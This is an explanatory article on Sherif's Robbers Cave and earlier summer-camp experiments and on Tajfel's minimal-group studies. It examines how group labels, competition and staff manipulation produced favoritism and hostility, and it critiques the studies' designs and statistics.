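# Minimal-Group and Robbers Cave Experiments: How Arbitrary Groups and Competition Produce Favoritism and Hostility

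## The two kinds of experiment and the terms they use

The Robbers Cave and minimal-group experiments are classic social psychology studies of how ordinary people come to favor their own group and, sometimes, become hostile to another. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran boys' summer camps in the United States in 1949, 1953 and 1954, the last of them at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. They formed the boys into groups and then set the groups against each other in contests. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, removed nearly all of these conditions. Around 1970 he began giving people only a group label and watching how they shared out money between strangers.

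The two lines of research found different things, though people often cite them together as if their findings were the same. A group label alone is usually enough to make people treat their own group somewhat better. Open hostility usually also requires competition, a threat, or a norm that makes attacking the other group acceptable.

### Real groups and bare labels

Sherif wanted to study real groups. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) define a group as a number of people who have fairly definite relations of status and role to one another and share norms that regulate their behavior. They rejected definitions improvised for a researcher's convenience. The camp staff therefore had to form two groups that met this definition before conflict between them could begin.

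The 1954 plan set aside five or six days for this stage. The staff would keep the two sets of boys apart and give each set tasks that required joint work, such as cooking a meal when everyone was hungry and the only food was uncooked. Leaders, followers and habits were supposed to emerge from this work, and they did. Sherif and colleagues report that by the end of the stage, each group had its own name, symbols, and places it regarded as "ours".

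The next stage was designed to create friction between the two groups. They competed in a tournament whose events counted toward a single score. Every member of the winning team would get a prize, and no boy could win one by himself. The staff also planned situations in which each group would see the other as an obstacle to something it wanted. In the last stage, they introduced superordinate goals, which both groups want and neither can reach alone. The boys thought they were at an ordinary camp and that the observers taking notes were their counselors.

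Tajfel's procedure has almost none of these features. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes how the experimenter sorts people into two groups at random, usually under the pretense that a trivial test determined the groups. Each person then works alone through a booklet, awarding sums of money to pairs of other people identified only by a code number and a group. The members don't meet, and they have no shared past or quarrel. Since nobody awards money to himself, favoring one's own group earns the decider nothing. This makes the task a costless allocation, unlike a costly allocation, in which the decider could have kept the money. A group defined only by its label is a minimal group, and Tajfel found that people favored their own group even under these conditions. The summary of his 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*,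 says cautiously that the mere fact of division is "apparently" enough.

Robbers Cave was not a minimal-group experiment. Tajfel's groups weren't groups by Sherif's definition, because they had no roles, ranks or norms of their own. Tajfel and Turner used a looser definition, under which a group exists when people see themselves as members of the same category, care about that to some degree, and roughly agree on the value of membership. The difference between the two kinds of group affects how easily researchers can identify causes. When trouble breaks out at a camp, the leaders, the norms, the days of shared work and the contest are all possible causes, whereas when someone in Tajfel's laboratory gives more money to group X than to group Y, there are few possible causes besides the label. But the laboratory participants only filled in booklets and had no chance to fight, so their choices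 can't show whether a label would ever lead to violence.

The camp study reached readers interested in AI through a December 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The post is now on the forum LessWrong, where MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Robbers Cave Experiment*, put it up for discussion again four years later. Yudkowsky wrote that dividing the boys into two groups was enough to start the conflict, which makes the camp sound like one of Tajfel's experiments. But the boys had spent days building groups with names and territory before they met, so any hostility they showed before the first contest is a finding about established groups.

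Researchers now run similar experiments on groups of AI agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gives language-model agents arbitrary group names and has them divide points, much as Tajfel did. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) vary how much material threat simulated groups face, which is closer to Sherif's question.

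### Favoritism, derogation and hostility

A person's in-group is the group they belong to, and an out-group is one they don't belong to. In-group favoritism means treating or rating one's own group better than another, whether or not the other group ends up worse off. Out-group derogation means describing or rating the other group negatively. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm the other group, shown in acts such as attack, destruction, or punishment that also leaves the punisher worse off.

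A baker works the morning shift in a kitchen that an evening shift also uses. If she saves the leftover pastries for her own shift but thinks the evening crew are good people, she shows only favoritism. If she complains at home that the evening crew are sloppy, but says the same about her own shift and splits the tips evenly between the two, she derogates the out-group without favoring or harming anyone. If she hides the key to the shared oven to wreck the evening's orders, she shows hostility. She isn't favoring her own shift, which loses the oven too, and she doesn't have a low opinion of the evening crew, who she would admit are the better bakers.

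The third case is odd, and in real life the three often occur together, though less consistently than one might think. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, describes a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she and Donald Campbell carried out. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on qualities like honesty and trustworthiness. But how highly a group thought of itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it wanted to keep from outsiders. One informant told them that "we have our ways and they have their ways." A survey of attitudes like social distance can't show who will attack whom, but this one is evidence against the common assumption that pride in one's own group and rejection of others rise and fall together.

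Derogation can also occur without hostility. Brewer notes that groups have lived in mutual contempt for long periods without going to war, because people tend to avoid what they despise. This peace is fragile, and the prospect of close contact can be enough to turn contempt into hatred. Hostility can also exist without any in-group loyalty. Brewer would rather class that as an individual's antipathy, like a phobia, than as behavior between groups, though she thinks many of the more virulent forms of racism are mostly hostility toward the out-group.

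Favoritism can do people a good deal of harm even when nobody wishes them ill. In the studies of racial and ethnic prejudice that Brewer reviews, members of out-groups were less likely to get help in ambiguous situations or the benefit of the doubt when they behaved badly.

Zero-sum competition, a contest in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, makes the three harder to tell apart. Sherif's tournament was zero-sum by design, but so is the milder task of dividing ten coins between a stranger from the in-group and one from the out-group. Someone who gives the in-group member seven coins and the other three may want to help the first or hurt the second, and the split is the same either way. As Brewer points out, people can favor their own group in a zero-sum situation without feeling hostile toward the other. To tell favoritism from hostility, an experimenter has to offer choices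 in which helping one side and harming the other are separate acts.

### Ruling out differences that were there before

An experimenter who wants to show that a contest or a group label caused the result has to make sure that the two groups didn't already differ in some way that would explain it. If a group of rich boys fights a group of poor boys at a camp, for example, the conflict may have started long before the camp.

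Sherif did this by selecting similar boys and matching the groups. The boys came from the same city and from stable, middle-class Protestant families, did well at school, and had not known each other before. The staff used school observations, teachers' evaluations and interviews in the boys' homes to make the two groups as alike as possible. Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave* lists height, weight, athletic ability, popularity, earlier camp experience and musicality among the traits they balanced. Sherif and colleagues therefore claim that differences of class, religion, ethnicity or family background can't explain the hostility that followed.

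Random assignment uses chance alone, such as a coin toss, to decide who goes into which group, so no trait of the person can influence the choice. If the experiment includes enough people, random assignment tends to balance all their traits, while matching balances only those that somebody thought to measure. With two dozen boys, though, chance might easily put most of the good athletes on one team, which is a sensible reason to match.

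In Tajfel's first design, subjects believed that a test had sorted them, so they may have favored people they thought were similar to themselves. Michael Billig and Tajfel ruled this out in 1973 by telling subjects that the grouping was random. Tajfel and Turner report that the favoritism remained, and that an openly random grouping produced more of it than similarity without grouping did.

Neither method can show which events after the split caused the result. For that, an experimenter needs comparison groups that go through only part of the treatment. Robbers Cave had one pair of groups, and both went through every stage. Comparing the stages shows that relations between the groups changed as the conditions did. It can't show what the same boys would have done if they had formed groups and met without competing.

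### What each theory expects of a label

Realistic conflict theory, which grew out of Sherif's work, holds that hostility between groups follows from incompatible goals and eases when the groups come to share a goal. Campbell, who named the theory, summed it up as "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict." The theory implies that a group label alone should have no effect, because it creates no conflict of interest.

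Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory as an alternative. In this theory, people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, want that part to look good, and judge it by comparing their group with others. A bare label should therefore be enough to produce favoritism, because it creates two groups and the experiment provides money as a way to compare them.

The two theories differ mainly about the effect of a label. Tajfel and Turner meant theirs to supplement the older one, realistic conflict theory. They accepted that conflicting interests often produce conflict between groups, but denied that such interests are necessary. If a label alone changes how people share money, realistic conflict theory is incomplete, though Sherif may still be right about what causes fights.

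Social identity theory also has three conditions. The person must see the membership as part of who they are, the situation must allow a comparison, and the other group must be worth comparing with. These conditions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always explain a label that had no effect by saying that the subjects never identified with it. A fair test therefore has to measure identification separately.

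The theories differ less on hostility. Tajfel and Turner distinguish competition for a prize from competition for standing. Groups that lose a prize should resent the winners for taking something from them, while groups that lose standing may accept that the other group is better if the comparison seems fair to them. So even in social identity theory, wanting one's group to come out ahead falls short of wanting to hurt the other group.

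Brewer cites a South African study that is consistent with this. In 1998, John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, but not toward English-speaking whites. They concluded that attachment to one's own group and hostility to another are related where people perceive a conflict, and are otherwise more or less independent. The study was longitudinal, meaning it followed attitudes over time, which can help show whether the attachment or the hostility came first. But it wasn't an experiment, because Duckitt and Mphuthing didn't control how much conflict people perceived. Something else about relations with Afrikaners could therefore explain the difference.

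### Two games and a unit of measurement

Many experiments on groups replace the booklet with a game for points or money.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect; each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, have teams of AI agents play it against each other.
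- In the public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all of them. With four players and a pot that doubles, each coin paid in returns only half a coin to the person who paid it, so keeping one's money pays best individually even though everyone does better if all contribute.

To compare results across such different tasks, researchers use a standardized effect size, written $d$. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

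$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

If people give in-group members 6 coins on average and out-group members 5, and the standard deviation is 2 coins, then $d$ is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because $d$ has no units, the same value can describe a gap in shared coins or a gap in electric shocks, so it helps to check what the subjects were handing out.

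## The 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave

On June 19 and 20, 1954, two buses brought 22 eleven-year-old boys from Oklahoma City to the camp, eleven each day. The staff had matched the two groups on background and excluded any boy who was failing at school, had no friends there, or had an unusually frustrating home life. An influential theory at the time held that people attack outsiders because of frustrations in their own lives, and Sherif and colleagues wanted boys whose behavior it couldn't explain. They also planned a fee of no more than $25 so that they could reasonably ask families not to visit.

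In two earlier camps, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues had let all the boys mix for a few days before dividing them into groups. They dropped that step in 1954, so no boy had a friend in the other group when the two met.

### A week apart

The staff kept the groups apart for about a week by staggering mealtimes and sending each group to a different part of the site. To get each group working together, they left a canoe that took several boys to carry near each cabin. They held a treasure hunt with a $10 reward that the boys could collect only if all of them were present when each note was read. They limited the camp shop to eight kinds of goods, so each group had to agree on a list.

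Leaders emerged within days. Brown (all names are the book's pseudonyms) at first took charge of the boys who later called themselves the Rattlers. He was the biggest, and he belonged to a clique of four that had formed during a half-hour wait for the bus. Brown played favorites when he handed out jobs, and the others got tired of it. By the fourth day Mills, one of the smallest boys, was leading the hike and choosing the campsite. Among the future Eagles, Craig became the leader.

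Each group also developed its own idea of how a boy should behave. After Mills hurt his toe and told nobody until bedtime, the other Rattlers stopped complaining about injuries. They also approved of cursing as part of being tough. The Eagles discouraged cursing, and even Craig cried when he got hurt, but they despised homesickness. When two homesick Eagles went home at the end of the week, leaving nine, Craig told the others that things would now improve. These habits cannot have come from differences in class or religion, because the staff had matched the boys on both. Yet within another week the Eagles were calling the Rattlers "cussers" and the Rattlers were calling the Eagles "sissies."

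### Resentment before the first game

The Rattlers chose their name on the sixth day, before any of them knew another group was in camp. They were already touchy about outsiders. That same day, three of them found paper cups at their swimming hole and were angry at whoever had been there, though Sherif and colleagues think the Rattlers had probably left the cups themselves.

On the seventh evening the staff let the Rattlers wander within earshot of the Eagles, who were playing on the ball field. The Rattlers wanted to "run them off" and "challenge them." By the next day they were calling the field, which they had worked to improve, "our diamond." The staff then told them, truthfully, that the other group wanted to challenge them, and the Rattlers were indignant that anyone might challenge them first.

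The Eagles were slower to react. The staff told them about the other group three days before the end of this stage, and none of them commented. They became interested when they heard the Rattlers playing in the distance. An Eagle named Wilson used a racist slur for the other campers, another boy asked whether the Eagles could play against them, and Craig told the staff to arrange a game. The Eagles chose a name only after this, when one of them asked whether the other group had one.

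There was some ill feeling at the camp before either group had lost anything to the other, but it is less clear how much this proves about group membership. Every boy had asked at some point about playing baseball against another team, and some had asked on the bus, before there were any groups. Boys played a lot of baseball where they came from, and wanting a game isn't hostility. The Rattlers' anger about the field is closer to hostility, but it had a practical cause, since two groups can't both have a ball field to themselves. Realistic conflict theory can explain that anger without a tournament.

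Wilson's slur is harder to explain by a conflict of interests, because he was insulting boys he had never met and presumably brought the word from home. On the other hand, the Eagles said nothing when they first heard of the other group, and the observers noticed no effect on them. This is the closest thing at the camp to a test of how merely knowing about an out-group affects an established group.

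### Four days of contests

The next stage began with a day of preparation. The Rattlers hung their flag on the backstop of the ball field and threatened anyone who might bother it. An Eagle named Myers suggested that "maybe we could make friends with those guys" so that nobody would hold a grudge.

At breakfast the next morning, each group saw the prizes on display: a trophy, medals and eleven four-bladed knives. The staff announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent pitching, cabin inspections, skits and a treasure hunt. The group with the highest total score would get the trophy, plus a knife and a medal for each member, and the other group would get nothing.

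The groups met for the first time at the opening baseball game. The Rattlers were on the field first, and the Eagles walked up behind their flag, singing the theme of the police series *Dragnet*. For a while the boys only looked at one another. Then Myers, who had wanted to make friends, called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt," and both sides began trading insults. A Rattler named Harrison, who had hurt his hand and couldn't play, arrived after the shouting had started and began yelling at the Eagles before he had spoken to anyone.

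The Rattlers won the game and, after supper, the first tug-of-war. They gave three cheers for the Eagles, and Mills said this showed they were good sports. On the way back to their cabin, the Eagles noticed the Rattlers' flag on the backstop. They tried to tear it up, then burned it and hung the remains back up.

The Rattlers found it in the morning. They agreed that one of them, Simpson, would ask the Eagles whether they had done it and start a fight if they said yes. The Eagles said yes. Each side grabbed and destroyed one of the other's flags, several boys fought, and the staff had to separate them before the day's baseball game could start. The Eagles won and cheered for the losers again, but the Rattlers who had played didn't answer.

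That day's tug-of-war lasted nearly an hour, because the Eagles had agreed to sit down and dig in their feet. It ended in a tie. The Rattlers thought the tactic was unfair, and when Mason, the Eagles' best athlete, offered to shake hands, they told him to shut up. According to Sherif and colleagues, the good manners ended at about this point.

At 10:30 that night the Rattlers darkened their faces and raided the Eagles' cabin. They turned over beds, ripped the mosquito netting and took a pair of Mason's jeans, which Mills painted orange and carried around the next day as a flag. The Eagles wanted to retaliate at once, but the staff stopped them after hearing that they meant to use rocks. In the morning the Eagles went to the Rattlers' empty cabin with sticks and bats and wrecked it, then filled socks with rocks in case the Rattlers came back.

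The Eagles won the tournament. While they were celebrating at the creek, the Rattlers raided their cabin again, set their boats loose and took their prize knives and medals. The Rattlers offered to return the prizes if the Eagles got down on their bellies and crawled. More fights followed, and the staff pulled the Rattlers away up the trail one at a time. By now boys were holding their noses near the other group, and both groups objected to eating in the hall at the same time. Some Eagles had said as early as the first day of contests, before supper, that they didn't want to eat with the Rattlers.

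### Losing, revenge and permission

Open hostility mostly came after a group had lost or felt cheated. The Eagles burned the flag right after the tug-of-war, having lost both of the day's events. The Rattlers' night raid followed a lost baseball game and a tug-of-war they thought unfair, and their last raid followed the loss of the whole tournament. The exception was the Eagles' morning raid, which was revenge. This pattern is good evidence that the contests mattered, and better evidence than the rise in hostility between the start and end of the tournament.

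Revenge, as well as the contests, drove the boys. Once the flag was burned, each side had a grievance that would have remained even if the staff had called off the tournament. The staff found that the flag burning had made most of their planned frustrations unnecessary.

The boys proposed far more raids than they carried out, and Sherif and colleagues report that neither group ever attacked without its leader's consent. Mills chose the time for both of the Rattlers' raids. He wanted the last one in daylight because the Eagles had called it cowardly to come at night. A Rattler named Martin said he would join the raid if the Rattlers won the tournament but not if they lost, since that would be bad sportsmanship. They lost, but he joined in anyway, and the staff had to hold him back from fighting.

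How a boy acted in the conflict could also raise or lower his standing in his own group. Craig walked away from the rope when the Eagles were losing the first tug-of-war, then pretended to be asleep during the night raid. He fell from first to fifth place in the observer's ranking, and Mason replaced him as leader. Brown, who had fallen to the bottom of the Rattlers for roughing up smaller boys, rose again after his size frightened the Eagles in the last raid.

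Sherif and colleagues had predicted that low-ranking boys would be the most aggressive, as a way of gaining status, but they judged their observations inconclusive. Testing the prediction required comparing how these boys behaved with and without their leaders watching, which the researchers didn't do. When a low-ranking boy suggested an attack, it happened only if higher-ranking boys took up the idea, which fits the view that attacks need the support of a group norm.

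### The staff's part

Sherif and colleagues openly describe much of what the staff did to keep the conflict going. The boys could see who had won a baseball game, but the staff judged the cabin inspections, the skits and the treasure hunt separately for each group. The staff adjusted the points for these events so that both groups would keep hoping to win the knives until the last day. The adjustments favored the Eagles because they had lost both events on the first day of contests. At meals, the staff raised the two scores on a chart of thermometers in front of everyone.

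The staff also had the Rattlers finish breakfast and go to the field first, so that they would find the burned flag and be waiting when the Eagles came.

The treasure hunt decided the tournament. Each group searched its own part of the camp, and the staff laid out the routes so that the Eagles would win. They announced times of 8 minutes 38 seconds for the Eagles and 10 minutes 15 seconds for the Rattlers. Two boys had already gone, and the staff feared that a defeat would break up the Eagles and that Mason would go home, leaving them without two intact groups to reconcile. The Rattlers responded to this arranged defeat with their last raid, which led to the worst fighting of the three weeks.

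The staff's interventions do not make the boys' hostility fake, and adjusting the score is one way to keep a contest close in order to study it. But the interventions make it hard to say what the experiment tested. The boys competed in a contest that neither side could pull ahead in, found an insult at a moment the staff had chosen, and lived among adults who stepped in when someone might get hurt but otherwise let the raids go ahead. An ordinary sports tournament has few of these features, so the camp is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary tournaments.

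The adults may also have influenced the boys in ways they didn't intend. Sherif and colleagues concede that even a counselor's silence could steer the boys, and that they hadn't managed to remove this influence. They suspected that some of the boys' bravery depended on knowing that adults were nearby. In their book, an Eagle finds the matches for the flag, but Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, writes that the staff supplied them.

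### What the boys said and guessed

The staff waited a day after the last raid before measuring attitudes, because they wanted something more stable than the anger of the moment. The groups spent that day apart except for one planned encounter in the evening, when the staff led the Rattlers on a hike past the Eagles' cabin. Mason shouted that the Eagles were under attack, and two of them hid in the bushes. Although the contests were over, the Rattlers still yelled insults and talked about cutting the Eagles' rope bridge, but they left it alone.

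The measurements at the end of this stage, together with an earlier one from the tug-of-war, came out as follows.

| Measure | Rattlers | Eagles |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the in-group | 73 of 78 (94%) | 62 of 67 (93%) |
| Unfavorable ratings of the out-group | 35 of 66 (53%) | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Favorable ratings of the out-group | 23 of 66 (35%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Favorable ratings of the in-group | 66 of 66 (100%) | 51 of 54 (94%) |
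| Average error in guessing the in-group's beans | +3.4 | +11.8 |
| Average error in guessing the out-group's beans | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| Median guess at the length of the tug-of-war (true time 48 minutes) | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Each boy privately told his group's observer which boys in the whole camp were his friends. About 93% of the choices went to the in-group, but there is no comparison figure to show how much of this was due to the conflict. Sherif and colleagues had decided not to ask after the first week because they thought that asking three times in three weeks would make the boys suspicious. At that point, the figure would have been 100%, since no boy had met anyone from the other group. Even if the games had been friendly, a boy who had spent two weeks with ten others and a few days playing against nine more would probably have named mostly the ten.

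The boys rated both groups on six words they had already used about each other: brave, tough, friendly, sneaky, smart alecks and stinkers. For each word, a boy chose whether it fitted all, most, some, a few or none of the group. "All of them are sneaky" counted as most unfavorable and "all of them are brave" as most favorable. Sherif and colleagues picked the six from a longer list because they expected these words to separate the groups clearly. The results therefore measure how strongly the boys held opinions they had already voiced, not how they would have rated the other group on, say, being clever or funny.

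The Eagles clearly thought badly of the Rattlers, since 76.9% of their ratings were unfavorable. The Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles were more mixed, with 53% unfavorable and 34.9% favorable. The book's text puts the favorable share at 24.9%, but the percentages in the accompanying table add up to 34.9%, and the counts match the higher figure. Sherif and colleagues call the ratings significantly unfavorable in both groups, but the Rattlers gave 35 unfavorable ratings and 23 favorable ones, and 58 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

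Even two days after the worst fight, the boys' ratings showed favoritism toward their own group more consistently than hostility toward the other. All 66 ratings that the Rattlers gave their own group were favorable, and so were about a third of their ratings of the Eagles.

One measure was a bean-collecting contest with a five-dollar reward for the winning group. Each boy had one minute to pick up beans scattered on the ground and drop them one at a time through a narrow tube into a bag, so nobody could see how well the others were doing. Afterward an experimenter called out each boy's name and projected what were supposedly his beans on a screen for five seconds. Everyone wrote down a guess at the number. The experimenter actually projected the same 35 beans every time, moving a few slightly between showings.

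Since every boy had the same number of beans, any difference in the guesses had to come from the judges or from the procedure. On average, the Rattlers guessed 3.4 beans too many for their own members and 0.3 too few for the Eagles. The Eagles guessed 11.8 too many for their own members and 4.6 too many for the Rattlers. For both groups, the difference between guesses for their own members and guesses for the other group was statistically significant.

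Sherif and colleagues had predicted that the boys would overestimate their own group's performance and underestimate the other group's. On this test, the boys did favor their own group by overestimating its performance, but they hardly underestimated the other group's. The Rattlers estimated the Eagles' performance almost exactly, and the Eagles credited the Rattlers with more beans than the Rattlers credited to themselves.

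The gap was about twice as large among the Eagles. Sherif and colleagues suggest that their recent victory had made them confident. It may also have been the order of the test, because a coin toss put all the Eagles on the screen before any of the Rattlers. If everyone's guesses drifted downward as the session went on, that would widen the gap for the Eagles and narrow it for the Rattlers. Suppose that the bias toward one's own group is $b$ beans for both groups, and that going first adds $d$ beans to everyone's guesses:

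$$b + d = 7.2, \qquad b - d = 3.7$$

This gives a bias of about 5.5 beans and a drift of about 1.8. Drift alone can't account for the results, because it would have made the Rattlers guess higher for the Eagles, and they didn't. Another possible explanation is that some boys thought generous guesses would help their side win the five dollars, since the staff presented the guessing as a regular part of the contest.

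On the morning after the long tug-of-war, observers asked each boy how long the contest had lasted after both teams sat down. The actual time was 48 minutes. The Eagles, who had nearly won, guessed between 22.5 and 45 minutes, and the Rattlers, who had nearly lost, guessed between one hour and three and a half hours.

The result is neat but is weak evidence of hostility. Time passes slowly for anyone who is tired and losing a tug-of-war, whatever he thinks of his opponents. The Rattlers had also stood and pulled for seven minutes before they sat down, and when the observers questioned them further, they couldn't separate the sitting part from the whole event. That took 55 minutes, so the typical Rattler's guess of an hour was close to right if he meant the whole event.

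### What one pair of groups can prove

The experiment ruled out the boys' backgrounds as the cause of the raids, which was an achievement at a time when many psychologists looked for the causes of prejudice in damaged individuals. It is harder to conclude that the contests caused the raids, partly because the camp provided few independent observations.

Take the ratings. The table counts 66 ratings of the Eagles, but they came from 11 boys who each rated six words. A boy who had just lost a fist fight with an Eagle would probably mark the Eagles down on several words at once, and pooling the ratings counts his one grudge several times. Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent observations a clustered set is worth. With $n$ ratings, $m$ from each boy, and a correlation of $\rho$ between ratings by the same boy, the number is

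$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ were 0.5, the 66 ratings would provide as much information as about 19 independent ratings. The book doesn't report $\rho$, so the true number could be higher or lower, but treating all 66 as independent overstates the evidence.

The boys' opinions weren't independent of one another either. After asking each boy how long the tug-of-war had lasted, the observers asked each group to agree on a single answer. All the Eagles agreed with Mason, their new leader, that it had lasted 45 minutes, though only one other Eagle had guessed that high on his own. If a leader can change seven boys' estimates of a game's length, he can probably change their opinions of the Rattlers too, so nine Eagles who say the Rattlers are sneaky may represent far fewer than nine independent opinions.

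This matters most when the experimenter's treatment applies to whole groups. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticize a medical trial in Thailand that put one cluster of patients in each condition. With this design, nobody can distinguish the effect of the treatment from the peculiarities of the cluster, however many patients each cluster contains. They recommend calling such a study a quasi-experiment.

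The Robbers Cave study offered even less basis for comparison, because its only pair of groups went through every stage. Some events were particular to that pair. One boy arrived late, and his delay led to a clique. Two homesick boys went home, which left the Eagles outnumbered. The Rattlers also left their flag hanging overnight where the losing team would walk past it. The week might have gone differently if they had taken the flag in that evening, but with only one pair of groups, there is no way to know how.

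Suppose someone had the money to run the camp many times. To separate the effect of competing from the effect of forming groups, they would need at least four kinds of camp:

- boys form groups for a week and then compete, as they did at Robbers Cave;
- boys form groups for a week and then meet for meals and swimming, with no contests;
- boys who have just arrived split into teams by a coin toss and compete the same day;
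- boys who have just arrived split into teams by a coin toss and simply share the camp.

If raids broke out about as often in the second kind of camp as in the first, established groups would be enough to cause them, and the tournament would have been unnecessary. If raids broke out in the third kind as well as the first, the week of cooking and carrying canoes would have been unnecessary. Both that week and the tournament may be necessary, as I would expect Sherif's account to predict, since it starts from established groups and blames their incompatible goals for the hostility.

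The camp's results don't show which of these possibilities is right, but an earlier study that Sherif and colleagues describe provides some evidence. In 1951 R. Avigdor, a doctoral student at New York University, worked with clubs of ten-year-old girls who had to put on a play together to earn money for club jackets. When the clubs were cooperating most closely, they rated one another favorably on 32 traits. Later two clubs got ahead with their play, a third came to a rehearsal and made trouble, and the others threw it out. These clubs then rated each other unfavorably. The earlier ratings show that established groups can meet and think well of each other, which suggests that the week of group formation at Robbers Cave wasn't enough by itself to make the boys despise one another. But Avigdor's girls turned against each other after a quarrel in which one club was thrown out, so her study doesn't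 show that a contest for prizes would have been enough.

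## Sherif's other camps, the archives and repetitions elsewhere

At Sherif's two earlier camps, as at Robbers Cave, two groups of boys competed for pocket knives that only the winners would get. The groups at the 1949 camp also became hostile, but those at the 1953 camp did not, or not for long. This is evidence against the view that such a contest is enough to make two groups enemies.

### Winsted, 1949

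At the first camp, at Winsted in Connecticut, all the boys spent the first days together, a stage that Robbers Cave left out. The staff noted who made friends with whom, then divided the boys into two groups, the Red Devils and the Bulldogs, and deliberately split up friends. Sherif wanted to rule out the simple explanation that boys are loyal to a group because they already like the people in it. Sherif and colleagues report that the boys' choices of friends shifted from their earlier friends to members of their new groups.

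The two groups became hostile as planned. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, a history based on the camps' surviving flags, photographs and field notes, describes boys collecting apples to throw at the other group. Sherif called this stockpiling ammunition. The staff never managed a lasting peace, though a softball game against an outside team eased the hostility for a while.

Some of the boys became suspicious of the adults. They asked Sherif, who was posing as the caretaker, whether his note-taking was part of the study, and one asked why he photographed only the disputes. Their suspicions didn't stop the groups from fighting.

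### Middle Grove, 1953

The second camp, at Middle Grove in upstate New York, was part of a three-year project for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $38,000. Sherif published an article on how its groups formed but never a full account of what followed. Perry (2016), in *Dirty mirror or focal lens*, reconstructs the story from letters, about 300 pages of observers' notes, and interviews with former campers and staff. Part of this work is a literary retelling. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) says that she sometimes added dialogue and gestures in her later book on the camps, and that the men's memories were often hazy. The staff's written records from the time are therefore better evidence than the scenes that depend on sixty-year-old memories.

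Twenty-four boys arrived on July 23 and spent two days together, swimming, shooting arrows and sleeping in one hall. On the third morning the camp director read out two lists of names and sent each group to its own tent. The lists separated boys who had become friends, and the staff had cameras ready to record their reactions. One boy cried as he went to get his luggage, and three asked to change groups. Sherif was pleased, because their unhappiness meant that the friendships were real, so he could test whether the new groups would replace them.

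The boys kept asking about their friends. Three boys from one group crept through the bushes to call to the other, and five ran to meet them before the staff turned them back. Some decided the adults had split them up as a punishment. One group became the Panthers, with a flag and printed shirts, while the other still had no name when the tournament began. Sherif had allowed five days for the groups to form, and they had already taken seven. He went ahead with the tournament because several Panthers wanted to go home.

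In the first baseball game, a runner knocked out the Panthers' catcher, a small boy named Doug Griset, and the Panthers accused the runner of doing it on purpose. They spat and swore at the other team until the director stopped the game and declared the Panthers the winners. The losers were so discouraged that Sherif worried they would stop competing. He supplied shirts for them to buy, and they named themselves the Pythons.

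On the second day of the tournament, Sherif cut the rope of the Panthers' American flag while they were at supper. In his role as caretaker, he then suggested that the two groups meet to discuss it. They shouted at each other at first, but then the Panthers offered to believe the Pythons if they swore on a Bible that they hadn't done it. The Pythons swore one by one, to applause from both sides. Jim Carper, an observer hiding in the rafters with a tape recorder, noted that this removed most of the violent hostility.

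After that the staff had to work to keep the contest bitter. They added events and rigged the third day in favor of the Pythons, but the Panthers noticed and accused the director of cheating. At an archery contest with no umpire, boys from both teams encouraged one another and fetched each other's arrows. When the Panthers won the tournament on the sixth day, they shook hands with the Pythons and suggested that the losers get a prize too.

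That night an assistant named Marvin Sussman wrecked the Panthers' tent while both groups were at their campfires. The Panthers ransacked the Pythons' tent in revenge, and one boy pulled out his new knife. But the Panthers soon took the Pythons to see the damage, and the boys began putting the tent back up together. One Panther argued that a boy named Winston had said the Pythons were innocent, and that Winston was no liar. Winston had been friends with one of the Panthers since the first days of camp. He later asked two of the staff whether this was an experimental camp. Sherif, furious with Sussman, nearly hit him and then called off the study.

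### Two observers, two stories

Middle Grove also provides a check on the observers, because two of them sometimes described the same scene. Carper wrote that on a camping trip O. J. Harvey, Sherif's main assistant, had told the boys to pull the tables together so they could eat as one group. Harvey wrote that one of the boys had given the order. A boy giving orders would be a sign that the group had found a leader, as Sherif predicted.

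In their notes on the second day, Carper described boys who had no interest in organized games, several of whom wandered around alone, but B. Jack White described boys volunteering to carry equipment and captain teams. White was Sherif's graduate student and had a dissertation to finish under him, while Carper had no such tie.

During the tournament, Sussman blamed Carper for letting the two groups be friendly and had Harvey take over as observer of the Pythons. Sherif also stopped including Carper in staff meetings. He excluded Herbert Kelman too, a psychologist whose job was to be the study's "scientific conscience." Kelman had complained that the staff were no longer just observing. He told Perry that it was like getting into a maze with a rat and pushing it.

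Harvey and White later co-wrote the report on Robbers Cave, but the two men who had been most willing to record awkward facts in 1953 had no part in writing it. That doesn't make the report false, and it discloses a good deal of rigging.

### What changed for 1954

Sherif and Harvey changed several things before the third camp:

- They dropped the shared first days. Sherif and colleagues explain that the first two camps had already ruled out personal friendship as the source of group loyalty.
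- They chose athletic boys. Harvey watched children in school playgrounds across Oklahoma City, on the theory that good athletes would compete harder and think worse of their opponents. At Middle Grove the boys had refused to play soccer on the second day, though it was also over 90 degrees.
- They wrote into the plan that the boys must not be able to discover the staff's role in the frustrations by comparing stories.
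- Harvey took charge of the organization. According to Perry, he and White had agreed to a third attempt only if he ran it.

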